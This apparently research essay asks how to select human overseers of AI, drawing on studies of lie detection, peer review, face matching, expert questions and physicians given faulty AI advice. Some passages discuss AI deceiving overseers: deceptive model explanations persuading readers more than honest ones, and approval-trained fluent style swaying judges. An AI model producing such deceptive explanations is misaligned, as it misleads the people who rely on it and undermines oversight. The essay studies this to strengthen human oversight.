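O'Sullivan also objected to the meta-analyses. Most of the judges in them were students, who had little experience of life, little feedback on their judgments and little reason to try hard. Many of the lies were also trivial. Ekman has long argued that liars with nothing to lose feel no strain and give nothing away, so on this view the experiments show only that people can't detect lies when the liar shows no signs of lying.

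There is some evidence, but not much, that lies are easier to detect when speakers have more to gain from being believed. In experiments that varied this motivation, the lies of motivated speakers were easier to detect by 0.17 standard deviations. When Bond and DePaulo compared whole studies instead, judges were right about 54% of the time with motivated speakers and 53% with unmotivated ones. Judges don't obviously do better with real crimes either. *The truth about lies* (2010) recounts a study in which police officers "could have flipped a coin and performed as well" when they watched people make public appeals about missing relatives, some of whom the speakers had killed.

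Ekman and O'Sullivan could point to professional groups that had done better. In a 1991 study, US Secret Service officers averaged 64%, and in a 1999 study with Mark Frank, a group of federal officers averaged 73%. Charles Bond later criticised both publications, and Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank replied in *Scoring and reporting*. They took his criticism as an accusation of incompetence in one case and of suppressing data in the other, and said his claims rested mainly on "a tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript they had never managed to publish. Bond and DePaulo think random variation is the most likely explanation for the occasional result of about 70%, because such results come from short tests or from a subset of the judges.

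Gary Bond, a different researcher from Charles, came closest to the kind of test the critics wanted. He filmed paroled felons making true and false statements, then showed the recordings to students and law enforcement staff. The two people who stood out, both women who worked as correctional officers for the US Bureau of Indian Affairs, scored above 80% in the first round and 90% when he tested them again. They didn't favor either verdict, and they decided quickly, using nonverbal cues. Charles Bond and O'Sullivan both commented on the study before it appeared in 2008.

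The second round of scores is unlikely to be due to luck. On a test of 20 statements, for example, someone who guesses has about one chance in 5,000 of getting at least 18 right. The two women were probably skilled at judging these speakers. But correctional officers deal with felons every day, so the result doesn't show that the women would do as well with anyone else. A developer would also have to search through many candidates to find each such person.

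### Skill in a live game

In most lie-detection studies, participants passively watch recordings. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, instead had 51 adults play a game in small groups. On each turn, one player got a card with instructions to give either a true or a false opinion on a topic, such as banning smoking in public places. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others decided whether to believe the player. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

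Accuracy was again 54%, but Wright and colleagues reported large individual differences. The better players were at detecting lies, the harder it tended to be to tell whether they were lying themselves, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither intelligence nor empathy predicted who would do well.

Players' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Each player judged roughly 40 or 80 statements, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.9 points on 40 statements or 5.6 on 80. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a true standard deviation of between 3.7 and 6.7 points, well above Bond and DePaulo's estimate. This range is rough because different groups heard different speakers, some of whom were easier to read, and because with only 51 players the observed standard deviation could easily be off by a point. If most players judged 40 statements, luck could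 account for nearly all of the variation in accuracy.

The correlation between lying well and detecting lies is harder to dismiss, because luck in one role shouldn't bring success in the other. The result needs to be replicated in a larger sample. If it holds up, people may differ in a general ability with deception that short tests with passive viewers miss.

### Why the differences are small

People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgments from uncertain evidence. A judge never sees the lie itself, only cues such as the amount of detail in a story, a higher voice or an implausible claim. The model treats accuracy, expressed as the correlation between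 verdicts and the truth, as a product of three numbers:

$$0.21 = 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

The 0.36 measures how well a statistical formula that combines the cues predicts whether the speaker is lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same cues predict the judges' verdicts, and it would be 1 if judges applied the cues with perfect consistency. The 0.93 measures how closely the judges' weighting of the cues matches the weighting that best predicts lying.

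People detect lies poorly mainly because the cues to deception are weak. If judges weighed those cues ideally and consistently, the correlation between their judgments and the truth would rise only from 0.21 to 0.36. In 249 studies of judgments about other things, cues correlated with the truth at an average of 0.80, and people's judgments did so at 0.56.

People hardly use the sign of lying they name most often. In surveys across 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly named sign in 51. It is not a valid sign, and the correlation between eye contact and being judged a liar was only −0.15. People tend to disbelieve speakers who seem incompetent or unsure, or whose stories are implausible, and some of these impressions are weakly connected to lying. Telling judges to stop watching people's eyes would therefore achieve little.

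Hartwig and Bond could not measure the 0.93 directly, so they calculated it from the other three numbers. They assumed that the part of lying the cues don't account for is unrelated to the part of the verdict they don't account for. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other kinds of judgment, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Weak cues would still be the biggest obstacle to detecting lies.

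Weak cues also explain why people differ so little. When a recording contains almost no evidence, even the best judge can't do much better than everyone else. But the amount of evidence varies between situations. In the middle half of Hartwig and Bond's samples, the strength with which cues predicted lying ranged from 0.24 to 0.65. Differences in skill may be larger at the upper end of that range, which would help explain how Gary Bond's two officers could stand out when people differ so little on average.

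### Questioning and training

Judges who lack evidence might do better by getting more of it. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested this in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014). Students played a trivia game for money with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. When the experimenter left the room, the partner suggested cheating. Some students cheated and others refused, so the experimenters didn't have to tell anyone to lie. An experienced interrogator then questioned the students about what had happened.

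The interrogator judged all 33 students correctly. Five other experts interviewed 89 more students and were right about 87 of them, or 98%. Levine and colleagues then showed recordings of expert interviews to ordinary students, who were right 94% of the time.

The students' success suggests that the experts did better mainly because of the questions they asked. A good question makes an honest person and a liar answer differently. For example, an interviewer can ask what the partner will say about the game, and a cheater has to guess whether the partner will confess. People watching the tape don't need much skill to interpret the answer. An interviewer may also get a confession, which removes the need to detect a lie.

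The near-perfect scores come from one kind of situation, in which the interviewers knew exactly what the students might have done and how. Questioning alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (2007) compared three styles of police interview about a staged event. Some interviewers accused the suspect, some asked a fixed list of questions, and some based their questions on what the suspect had already told them. Accusations drew short denials with few clues. Yet police officers who watched the recordings were no more accurate with one style than another, though they more often accused honest people of lying after watching the accusatory interviews.

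Parole hearings give similar indirect evidence that face-to-face contact can help a practised liar as much as it helps the judge. According to *The truth about lies*, psychopaths are more than twice as likely as other offenders to win parole after an interview, even though they reoffend at a high rate.

Training improves accuracy a little. Porter, Woodworth and Birt (*Truth, lies, and videotape*, 2000) trained 32 Canadian parole officers to detect lies and tested them on recordings before and after. The training took two days, five weeks apart, and 20 officers came back for the second. They went from 40% correct on the first set of recordings to 77% on the last. But students who received no training or feedback scored 63% on that last set, so much of the improvement probably came from easier recordings or from practice. Each set also had only six speakers, so one or two liars who were unusually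 easy to spot could have raised everyone's score.

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 controlled studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016). Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, or about 4 percentage points on a test of 16 statements. Trained people caught more lies without believing fewer truths, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Training people to focus on what a statement says worked better than training them to focus on body language or tone of voice. A short course improves accuracy at detecting lies more than selecting the top tenth of judges would.

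### From demeanour to written argument

Overseers of AI systems mostly read text, with no face or voice to study, but in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, most of the useful evidence was in the words. People who read transcripts were about as accurate as people who watched recordings with sound, and more accurate than people who watched silent video, who were right 50.5% of the time.

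A written argument also gives the reader much more evidence than a minute of video. The flaw in a false proof or a faulty summary is on the page, and a reader with enough time and knowledge can find it, look up a claim or ask for the missing step. Lie-detection experiments deliberately remove these opportunities by making judges decide on the spot, without outside information. In everyday life, people who catch lies usually do so days or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. The tiny spread in people's ability to detect lies from demeanour therefore doesn't imply an equally small spread in judging arguments, where the evidence is stronger and differences in skill can show more.

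Levine's results carry over best to oversight methods in which the judge can ask questions. In the informal debates that Irving and Askell ran, the judges who could interrupt all picked the honest side. An overseer who knows what to ask may be more useful than one who is good at judging the answers, and a selection test that only shows candidates finished transcripts would not measure skill at questioning. A developer could split the two jobs between a few skilled questioners and a larger number of ordinary judges. However, questions that expose human liars might not work on an AI system, which may have no memory of what it did or no stable account to contradict.

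Other findings give reason for caution with text too. Speakers' credibility affected verdicts far more than the judge's ability did, and first impressions can persist. O'Sullivan describes an experiment in which people saw a man's photograph for one second and later judged whether he was lying in an interview. They rarely believed him if they had found his face untrustworthy. A language model's fluent, assured style could influence readers in a similar way. Developers can also train a model's style on human approval, and no human liar can match that training.

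How the developer phrases the question may also matter. O'Sullivan cites a study in which observers did no better than chance at naming liars, but became more accurate when asked whether the speaker looked comfortable. In another study, asking whether the speaker was thinking hard helped. People seem reluctant to call someone a liar even when they notice something wrong. An overseer might likewise find it easier to mark a step in an argument as unsupported than to call the whole argument deceptive.

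In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,200 people rated whether statements such as news headlines were true, then saw an AI system's verdict and its explanation. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and made false headlines more believable than a wrong verdict without an explanation. People were not reliably protected by scoring well on cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning the first answer that comes to mind. But explanations were less convincing when their reasoning did not bear on the conclusion, so readers did respond to at least one kind of flaw.

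## Do credentials and experience predict who will find errors?

Police officers and other professionals who deal with liars are no better than anyone else at detecting lies, but the short videos used to test them may contain too few clues for expertise to help. An error in a scientific paper or a computer program is on the page, where a reader who knows enough can find it. If credentials identify good judges anywhere, they should do so when the task is finding errors like these.

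### Errors in papers and programs

Scientific journals choose reviewers by their field and their standing in it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Short training courses barely helped, and the averages on the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where something other than chance influenced which patients got which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

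*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two similar trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the other, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

A credentialed reviewer therefore misses about 70% of the serious errors in a paper. Nobody gave the same papers to people without the credential, so this doesn't show that the credential is worthless. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that when experts do badly on a test that no novices took, we can't tell from their scores whether they lack expertise or the test fails to measure it.

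The trials suggest that reviewers differ a great deal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, scores on Schroter's first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. Subtracting the variances leaves a true spread of about 1.3 errors, or 15 percentage points, whereas Bond and DePaulo estimated a spread of less than one point for lie detection. If these differences are stable, keeping only the reviewers who scored in the top tenth on a single test paper would raise the average number of errors found from 2.6 to about 4.2. Some of the spread is probably due to effort, though, since a reviewer in a hurry will miss many errors in the same paper. Only a second paper would show whether that reviewer is usually so careless.

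Editors may not be able to tell from a CV who the good reviewers are. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors had rated 2,856 of their reviews on a five-point scale. Academic rank didn't predict the ratings, and neither did training in critical appraisal or having led a funded research project. Reviewers from university-run hospitals did somewhat better. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model that combined everything in the survey would pick out the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

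An earlier study that Callaham and Tercier describe seems to show the opposite. Reviewers under 40 who worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, whether reviewers know who wrote a paper depends on the journal's procedure rather than the person, and editors may be generous to people they know. All this research also relies on editors' opinions of reviews, and an editor who overlooks the same flaw as the reviewer will probably rate the review too highly.

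Security researchers can score reviewers more reliably by using code with known vulnerabilities. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't more accurate. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, adds that education didn't correlate with effectiveness either, although the reviewers varied considerably. With only 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to reach statistical significance, so experience could still have had a modest effect.

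Edmundson and colleagues also found that developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill was therefore response bias, meaning that some developers were readier to report a problem. The trials with journal reviewers can't separate skill from response bias, because they count the planted errors that reviewers found but not the sound passages that reviewers criticised.

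### Passport officers and faces

The clearest comparison of professionals with novices comes from face matching, a task that seems easy. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office, who check people against photographs for a living. They had done the job for more than eight years on average, and nearly all had taken a course on comparing faces.

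In the first test, 30 officers had ten seconds per student to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student in front of them. The students didn't know which photo was showing, so they couldn't give away the answer. Officers rejected 6% of the genuine photos and accepted 14% of the false ones, a d′ of about 2.6. That is far better than anyone does at detecting lies, but the test was easier than the job. The genuine photos were a few days old, and the researchers had chosen each impostor from a handful of students, whereas a real fraudster can look for a close double.

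White and colleagues also gave officers the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which people see 40 pairs of faces and say whether each pair shows one person or two. Officers averaged 79.2% correct, slightly below the 81.3% averaged by 194 people from the general population. In a third test, officers were about as accurate as students, though they took much longer over each pair. Years in the job didn't predict accuracy on any of the three tests (the correlations were −0.24, about zero and −0.11). Many officers took more than one test, so the three results aren't independent, but they make a large benefit from experience unlikely.

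Individual officers' scores nevertheless ranged from below 70% to 100%. On the Glasgow test, their scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Luck alone would produce one of about 6.4, so the standard deviation of their true skill was about 8 points, the same as in the invented example of 1,000 candidates. By the selection-gain formula, keeping the top tenth of officers on this 40-item test would raise average accuracy by about 11 points. White and colleagues also concluded that passport offices should choose staff by testing how well they match faces.

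A related experiment tested a task closer to overseeing AI. Some passport offices use face recognition software to list possible matches from a database, and an officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* compared untrained students with officers who check an average of 60 such lists a day. Both groups were wrong about half the time. A small group of specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, did about 20 percentage points better. Daily use of the system therefore didn't predict accuracy, but being a specialist examiner did, perhaps because specialist training improved the examiners or because the agencies picked people who were already good.

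### Reputation and agreement among experts

A developer who can't test candidates might ask other experts whom they trust. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) examined whether such opinions are accurate. They held six workshops for 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, weeds and frogs. The participants introduced themselves, rated how well they expected one another to do on a test, and then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew.

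People largely agreed about who the experts were. The ratings others gave them correlated with their ratings of themselves at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a minute or so about each other. The ratings also rose with years of experience, but they had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy in any of the six groups.

Burgman and colleagues were right to conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their figures don't show that it is useless. The six correlations, weighted by group size, average about 0.18 in favour of people with higher status, with a margin of error running from roughly zero to 0.36. A test of five to ten questions is also unreliable, which makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. If the tests had a reliability of 0.4, for example, a correlation of 0.18 with scores would imply one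 of about 0.28 with skill.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Those with the title of doctor or professor were not clearly more accurate than the rest, and neither employer nor age made a clear difference. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated.

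Experts can also disagree about the right answer. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short proof of a familiar calculus result, that the integral of $1/x$ is $\ln x$, was valid. The proof swapped the order of a limit and an integral, which is not always allowed, without explaining why it is allowed in this case. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that 29 of the mathematicians accepted the proof and 80 rejected it. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

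When the researchers told the 29 about the swap, 24 said that it wasn't enough to make the proof invalid. Most of the disagreement came from different views of how much a proof has to spell out, rather than from missed errors. If a developer had pure mathematicians write the answer key for a test of this kind, applied mathematicians would lose marks for following a different convention. The developer could avoid that by telling candidates which standard to apply.

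Such disputes are probably confined to borderline cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the ordinary proofs were valid. When a proof contains a plain mistake, research mathematicians reject it much more reliably than first-year students do.

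### Questions that need specialist knowledge

Knowledge of a field matters most on questions that can't be answered without it. David Rein and colleagues (2023) built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field wrote the questions. Others with the same training answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

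The 31-point gap between experts and outsiders is still the best evidence for hiring by credential, although AI systems have since outscored both groups. It is about three times what the developer in the running example gained by keeping the top tenth of candidates. The outsiders were able people with plenty of time and a search engine, but that didn't make up for not knowing the field. The gap is larger than it would be on a random sample of questions from these fields, because the project paid writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong. It also measures how well people answer questions on their own, and an overseer who reads somebody else's reasoning might need less knowledge to see where it fails.

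Even experts with a doctorate in the relevant field make many mistakes. In GPQA, their accuracy was 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. About a quarter of their wrong answers were therefore mistakes they could identify after seeing an explanation, which an overseer may never get.

Expert review doesn't reliably catch such errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that academics around the world wrote in 2024 and reviewers with graduate degrees checked. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. The instructions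 let reviewers skip a full check that would take more than five minutes, so they were not entirely to blame.

Esposito and Zhang (2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*) argue that as AI systems improve, only questions written by a small elite of experts can still distinguish the best systems, making elite judgment scarce and expensive. Their data come from a platform with more than 1,000 credentialed professionals and cover what buyers pay for such people. A high price shows that buyers believe in the credential, but it doesn't show that credential holders judge more accurately than cheaper candidates.

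### Physicians with faulty AI advice

An overseer's job is to notice when an AI system is wrong. In medicine, researchers can deliberately give physicians false AI advice, which directly tests whether credentials help them notice errors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians who had the right answer gave it up about 35% of the time when the model gave a wrong one.

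Physicians switched to the model's answer more often when a citation supported it, even when the answer was wrong. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians switched 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, they switched 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% with one. Citations were therefore associated with a larger rise in the acceptance of bad advice (57 points) than of good advice (43 points). Questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that physicians treated a citation as a reason to stop checking.

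In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer about a rare blood disease often kept the diagnosis they already had or changed to a worse one. They did no better after reading the model's reasoning.

All these people had medical degrees, so the degree alone doesn't protect against bad advice, but more experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

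| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by 26 points when they were wrong. A selection test that used only correct suggestions would have found almost no difference between the two groups, even though the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to resist a mistake. Even they were wrong on more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions.

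Other studies point in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI advice more often than their colleagues, and that people defer more when the advice is harder to check. In a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents at two levels of training, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the more senior residents had about a tenth the odds of being swayed by the AI system. An effect this large from such a small sample will probably shrink in a replication, but it would have to shrink a great deal to disappear.

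These results are more favourable to experience than those for passport officers or journal reviewers. A radiologist who has seen thousands of mammograms may already have a firm opinion before the suggestion arrives, while a beginner has little knowledge to judge it by. If so, experience protects an overseer only on questions where it has produced real knowledge.

### When experience builds skill

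James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) examined why some professions get better with practice and others don't. Experts tend to perform well in livestock judging, astronomy, chess and grain inspection, and badly in clinical psychology, parole decisions, staff selection and stockbroking. Shanteau attributed the difference mainly to the work rather than the people. Experts who perform well mostly judge things that don't change much, face similar problems repeatedly, can break a problem into parts and find out when they are wrong. Those who perform badly mostly have to predict human behaviour, which changes, and they seldom learn clearly whether they were right.

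Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of experts, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgments are often excellent. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the situation must be regular enough that visible signs reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Anaesthetists usually see the effect of a decision within minutes, but radiologists may never hear whether a diagnosis was right. People still become more confident even when either condition is missing, so confidence is no evidence of skill.

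Passport officers meet the first condition but not the second. Faces provide real evidence of identity, as the officers with perfect scores showed. But an officer who accepts a false photo will almost never find out, and White and colleagues think this is why officers learned so little from years of practice. Burgman and colleagues give weather forecasters as an example of experts who do improve, and forecasters learn the next day whether it rained.

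The feedback has to contain the right answer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 journal reviewers. Some received training or mentoring, and some received the editor's ratings of their reviews. None of this clearly improved the quality of later reviews, though the estimate was imprecise. Reviewers can learn from a rating of three out of five that they could have done better, but not which error they missed.

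By these criteria, ordinary experience of overseeing AI is unlikely to build much skill. An overseer who approves a subtly wrong answer usually hears nothing more about it. When developers update the model, its mistakes change, so some of what the overseer has learned goes out of date. Developers could provide feedback by telling overseers how they did on seeded items, but they would then have to replace every item they reveal.

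Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without noticing where their skill ends. A chemist who is good at designing syntheses may have had no practice at spotting a false step in a fluent explanation of one.

### A minimum requirement or a ranking

People with a PhD in the right field scored 31 points higher on GPQA than people without one, but reviewers' academic rank did not predict how good their reviews were. Both results make sense if credentials work as a threshold. People would need enough knowledge to do the task, but beyond that, further degrees, promotions and years of experience would add little.

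A test of research methods among neuroscientists fits this pattern. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports that undergraduates scored 59%, while PhD students and postdoctoral researchers both scored 74%. The subject of people's first degree mattered more than whether they called themselves experts. Those with a first degree in a methods subject who called themselves "no expert" scored 86%, while psychology graduates who called themselves experts scored 79%. The right credential therefore shows knowledge the task uses, and a more prestigious one in a neighbouring field may be less useful.

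Range restriction makes a threshold easy to overlook. Suppose half of a developer's candidates are specialists who average 65% and half are outsiders who average 34%, as on GPQA. Suppose also that skill within each half has a standard deviation of 8 points, a figure invented for this example. Across the whole pool, the correlation between holding the credential and skill is 0.89. Among the specialists alone, that correlation can't be calculated because everyone has the credential, and a measure such as years since graduation may be unrelated to the remaining differences in skill. A researcher who studied only the specialists could easily conclude that training doesn't matter.

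Much of the research on experts includes only people who are already qualified. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* stops using reviewers who regularly get bad ratings, so only 189 of the 2,856 reviews that Callaham and Tercier analysed were unsatisfactory. Their results show that an editor shouldn't use academic rank to choose among qualified people, but they can't show whether a medical degree helps, because practically everyone in the study was medically trained.

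Passport officers are a different case, because White and colleagues compared them with outsiders and still found that the officers had no advantage. Face matching doesn't depend on knowledge that a course can provide, so there is no threshold of knowledge to meet, and a firm that insisted on experience would turn away good candidates for no benefit. A developer can find out whether an oversight task resembles GPQA or face matching by giving the same test to a few dozen people with the credential and a few dozen without it.

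Where a threshold does exist, the developer can use both methods. In the example, hiring only specialists raises average skill from 49.5% to 65%, and keeping the top tenth of the specialists on a 30-item test raises it by another 9.5 points. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* gives some support for using both at journals. It notes that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology get better ratings, and proposes using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers identify problems.

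The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but it doesn't say how to establish competence. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately. If two officers each accepted 14% of false photos, as in Sydney, and their mistakes were independent, about 2% of false photos would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because a lookalike who fools one officer will often fool the other.

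The Act does not stop an organisation from treating a job title as proof of competence, and courts often treat expert witnesses similarly. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian criminal case and found information about how well they could perform their methods for only three of them. One of the three, a bloodstain pattern specialist, demonstrated the method live in court and then conceded that some of the classifications in the original evidence had been wrong.

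## Do reasoning tests predict who will see through a bad argument?

Journal reviewers with much the same qualifications differ widely in how many errors they find. Part of the difference may lie in how they think, which a CV doesn't show. Psychologists have written short reasoning tests that a developer could give to thousands of candidates in an afternoon:

- The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20. It costs 5 cents.
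- Numeracy tests measure skill with proportions and probabilities. An item in the Berlin Numeracy Test describes a town of 1,000 people, half of whom sing in a choir. If 100 of the singers and 300 of the others are men, what is the chance that a randomly chosen man sings? The answer is 100 out of 400, or 25%.
- The actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale is a questionnaire about how people should treat evidence. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, give a typical statement to agree or disagree with: "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs".
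- The Watson–Glaser appraisal is a commercial test that many law firms use. In one part, candidates say whether an argument is strong or weak. If the question were whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a weak argument would be that the mayor dislikes driving.

### Separating quality from agreement

People may call an argument good because they like its conclusion. In 1997, Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the Argument Evaluation Test, which measures how much a person's judgment of an argument depends on its quality and how much on their own opinion. Candidates first say how far they agree with a list of opinions. They then read 23 short exchanges in which a character called Dale defends one of these opinions, a critic objects and Dale replies. Taking the stated facts as true, they rate only the reply, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

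An online forum discussion, *How to test rationality*, reproduces an exchange about a government project to develop an efficient jet engine. Dale wants to continue because the engine could save $1.5 billion. A critic answers that finishing it will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that stopping would waste the $4 billion already spent. This reply is poor because that money is gone whatever the government does. The eight experts who wrote the answer key gave it a median rating of 1.5.

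Simply comparing a candidate's ratings with the experts' would favour anyone who happened to agree with Dale wherever Dale argued well. The scorer instead fits an equation to each candidate's 23 ratings, with everything measured in standard deviations from its average:

$$\text{rating} = b_Q \times \text{quality} + b_B \times \text{prior belief} + \text{error}$$

Quality is the experts' rating, and prior belief is how much the candidate agreed with Dale beforehand. The candidate's score is $b_Q$, which shows how strongly the candidate's ratings follow quality when prior belief is held constant.

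Suppose Ana has weights of 0.6 for quality and 0.1 for belief, while Ben has 0.2 and 0.5. Both read a reply that is one standard deviation worse than average and defends an opinion they hold one standard deviation more firmly than average. Ana's expected rating is −0.6 + 0.1, or 0.5 standard deviations below her average. Ben's is −0.2 + 0.5, or 0.3 standard deviations above his average, because his agreement with the reply outweighs its poor quality.

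In Stanovich and West's studies of American students, scores on the test correlated at 0.36 and 0.37 with scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam. Open-minded thinkers also did better than less open-minded people of similar ability.

Most people behave more like Ben than Ana when the subject is political. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) recounts an experiment in which agreement with an argument's conclusion affected ratings about 2.5 times as much as the argument's quality did. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* puts the ratio at about three in a later experiment, where asking for people's opinions after the ratings instead of before made no difference. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, people rated arguments that contradicted themselves above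 arguments that relied on an authority. Some readers may have taken the contradictory sentence for a fair concession.

The Argument Evaluation Test has a questionable answer key. The eight experts' median rating of Dale's reply was 1.5, which means that four called it very weak and four rated it higher. Some other items have a median of 2.5, so half the experts thought the reply weak and half thought it strong. A participant in the forum discussion compares this to marking a mathematics test by averaging mathematicians' different answers.

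The scores are also imprecise, because each is based on only 23 ratings. The standard error of $b_Q$ is about 0.18 for both Ana and Ben. The gap of 0.4 between them is only about one and a half times its own standard error, so their scores could easily be much closer on a second test.

### False headlines

Studies of misinformation, in which people say whether news headlines are true, have much larger samples. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2019 that people believe false headlines because they don't stop to think, rather than because they reason in a biased way. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* summarises their main evidence, which is that people with high CRT scores believe fewer false headlines, even ones that suit their own views. But someone who doubted every headline would also believe fewer false ones.

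Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments, and estimated effects on sensitivity separately from effects on response bias. People were right 68% of the time, and their average d′ was 1.19, far above the 0.24 for lie detection. The table compares values one standard deviation above the average with values one standard deviation below.

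| | Difference in d′ | Difference in readiness to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| CRT score | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Education | +0.07 (no clear effect) | +0.10 |
| How well the headline suits the judge's politics | +0.10 (no clear effect) | +0.29 |

These estimates imply that a person with a low CRT score recognises 64% of typical false headlines and 69% of typical true ones. A person with a high score recognises 81% of the false ones and 74% of the true ones. The advantage is 17 percentage points on false headlines but only 5 on true ones, because high scorers are more discerning and more suspicious.

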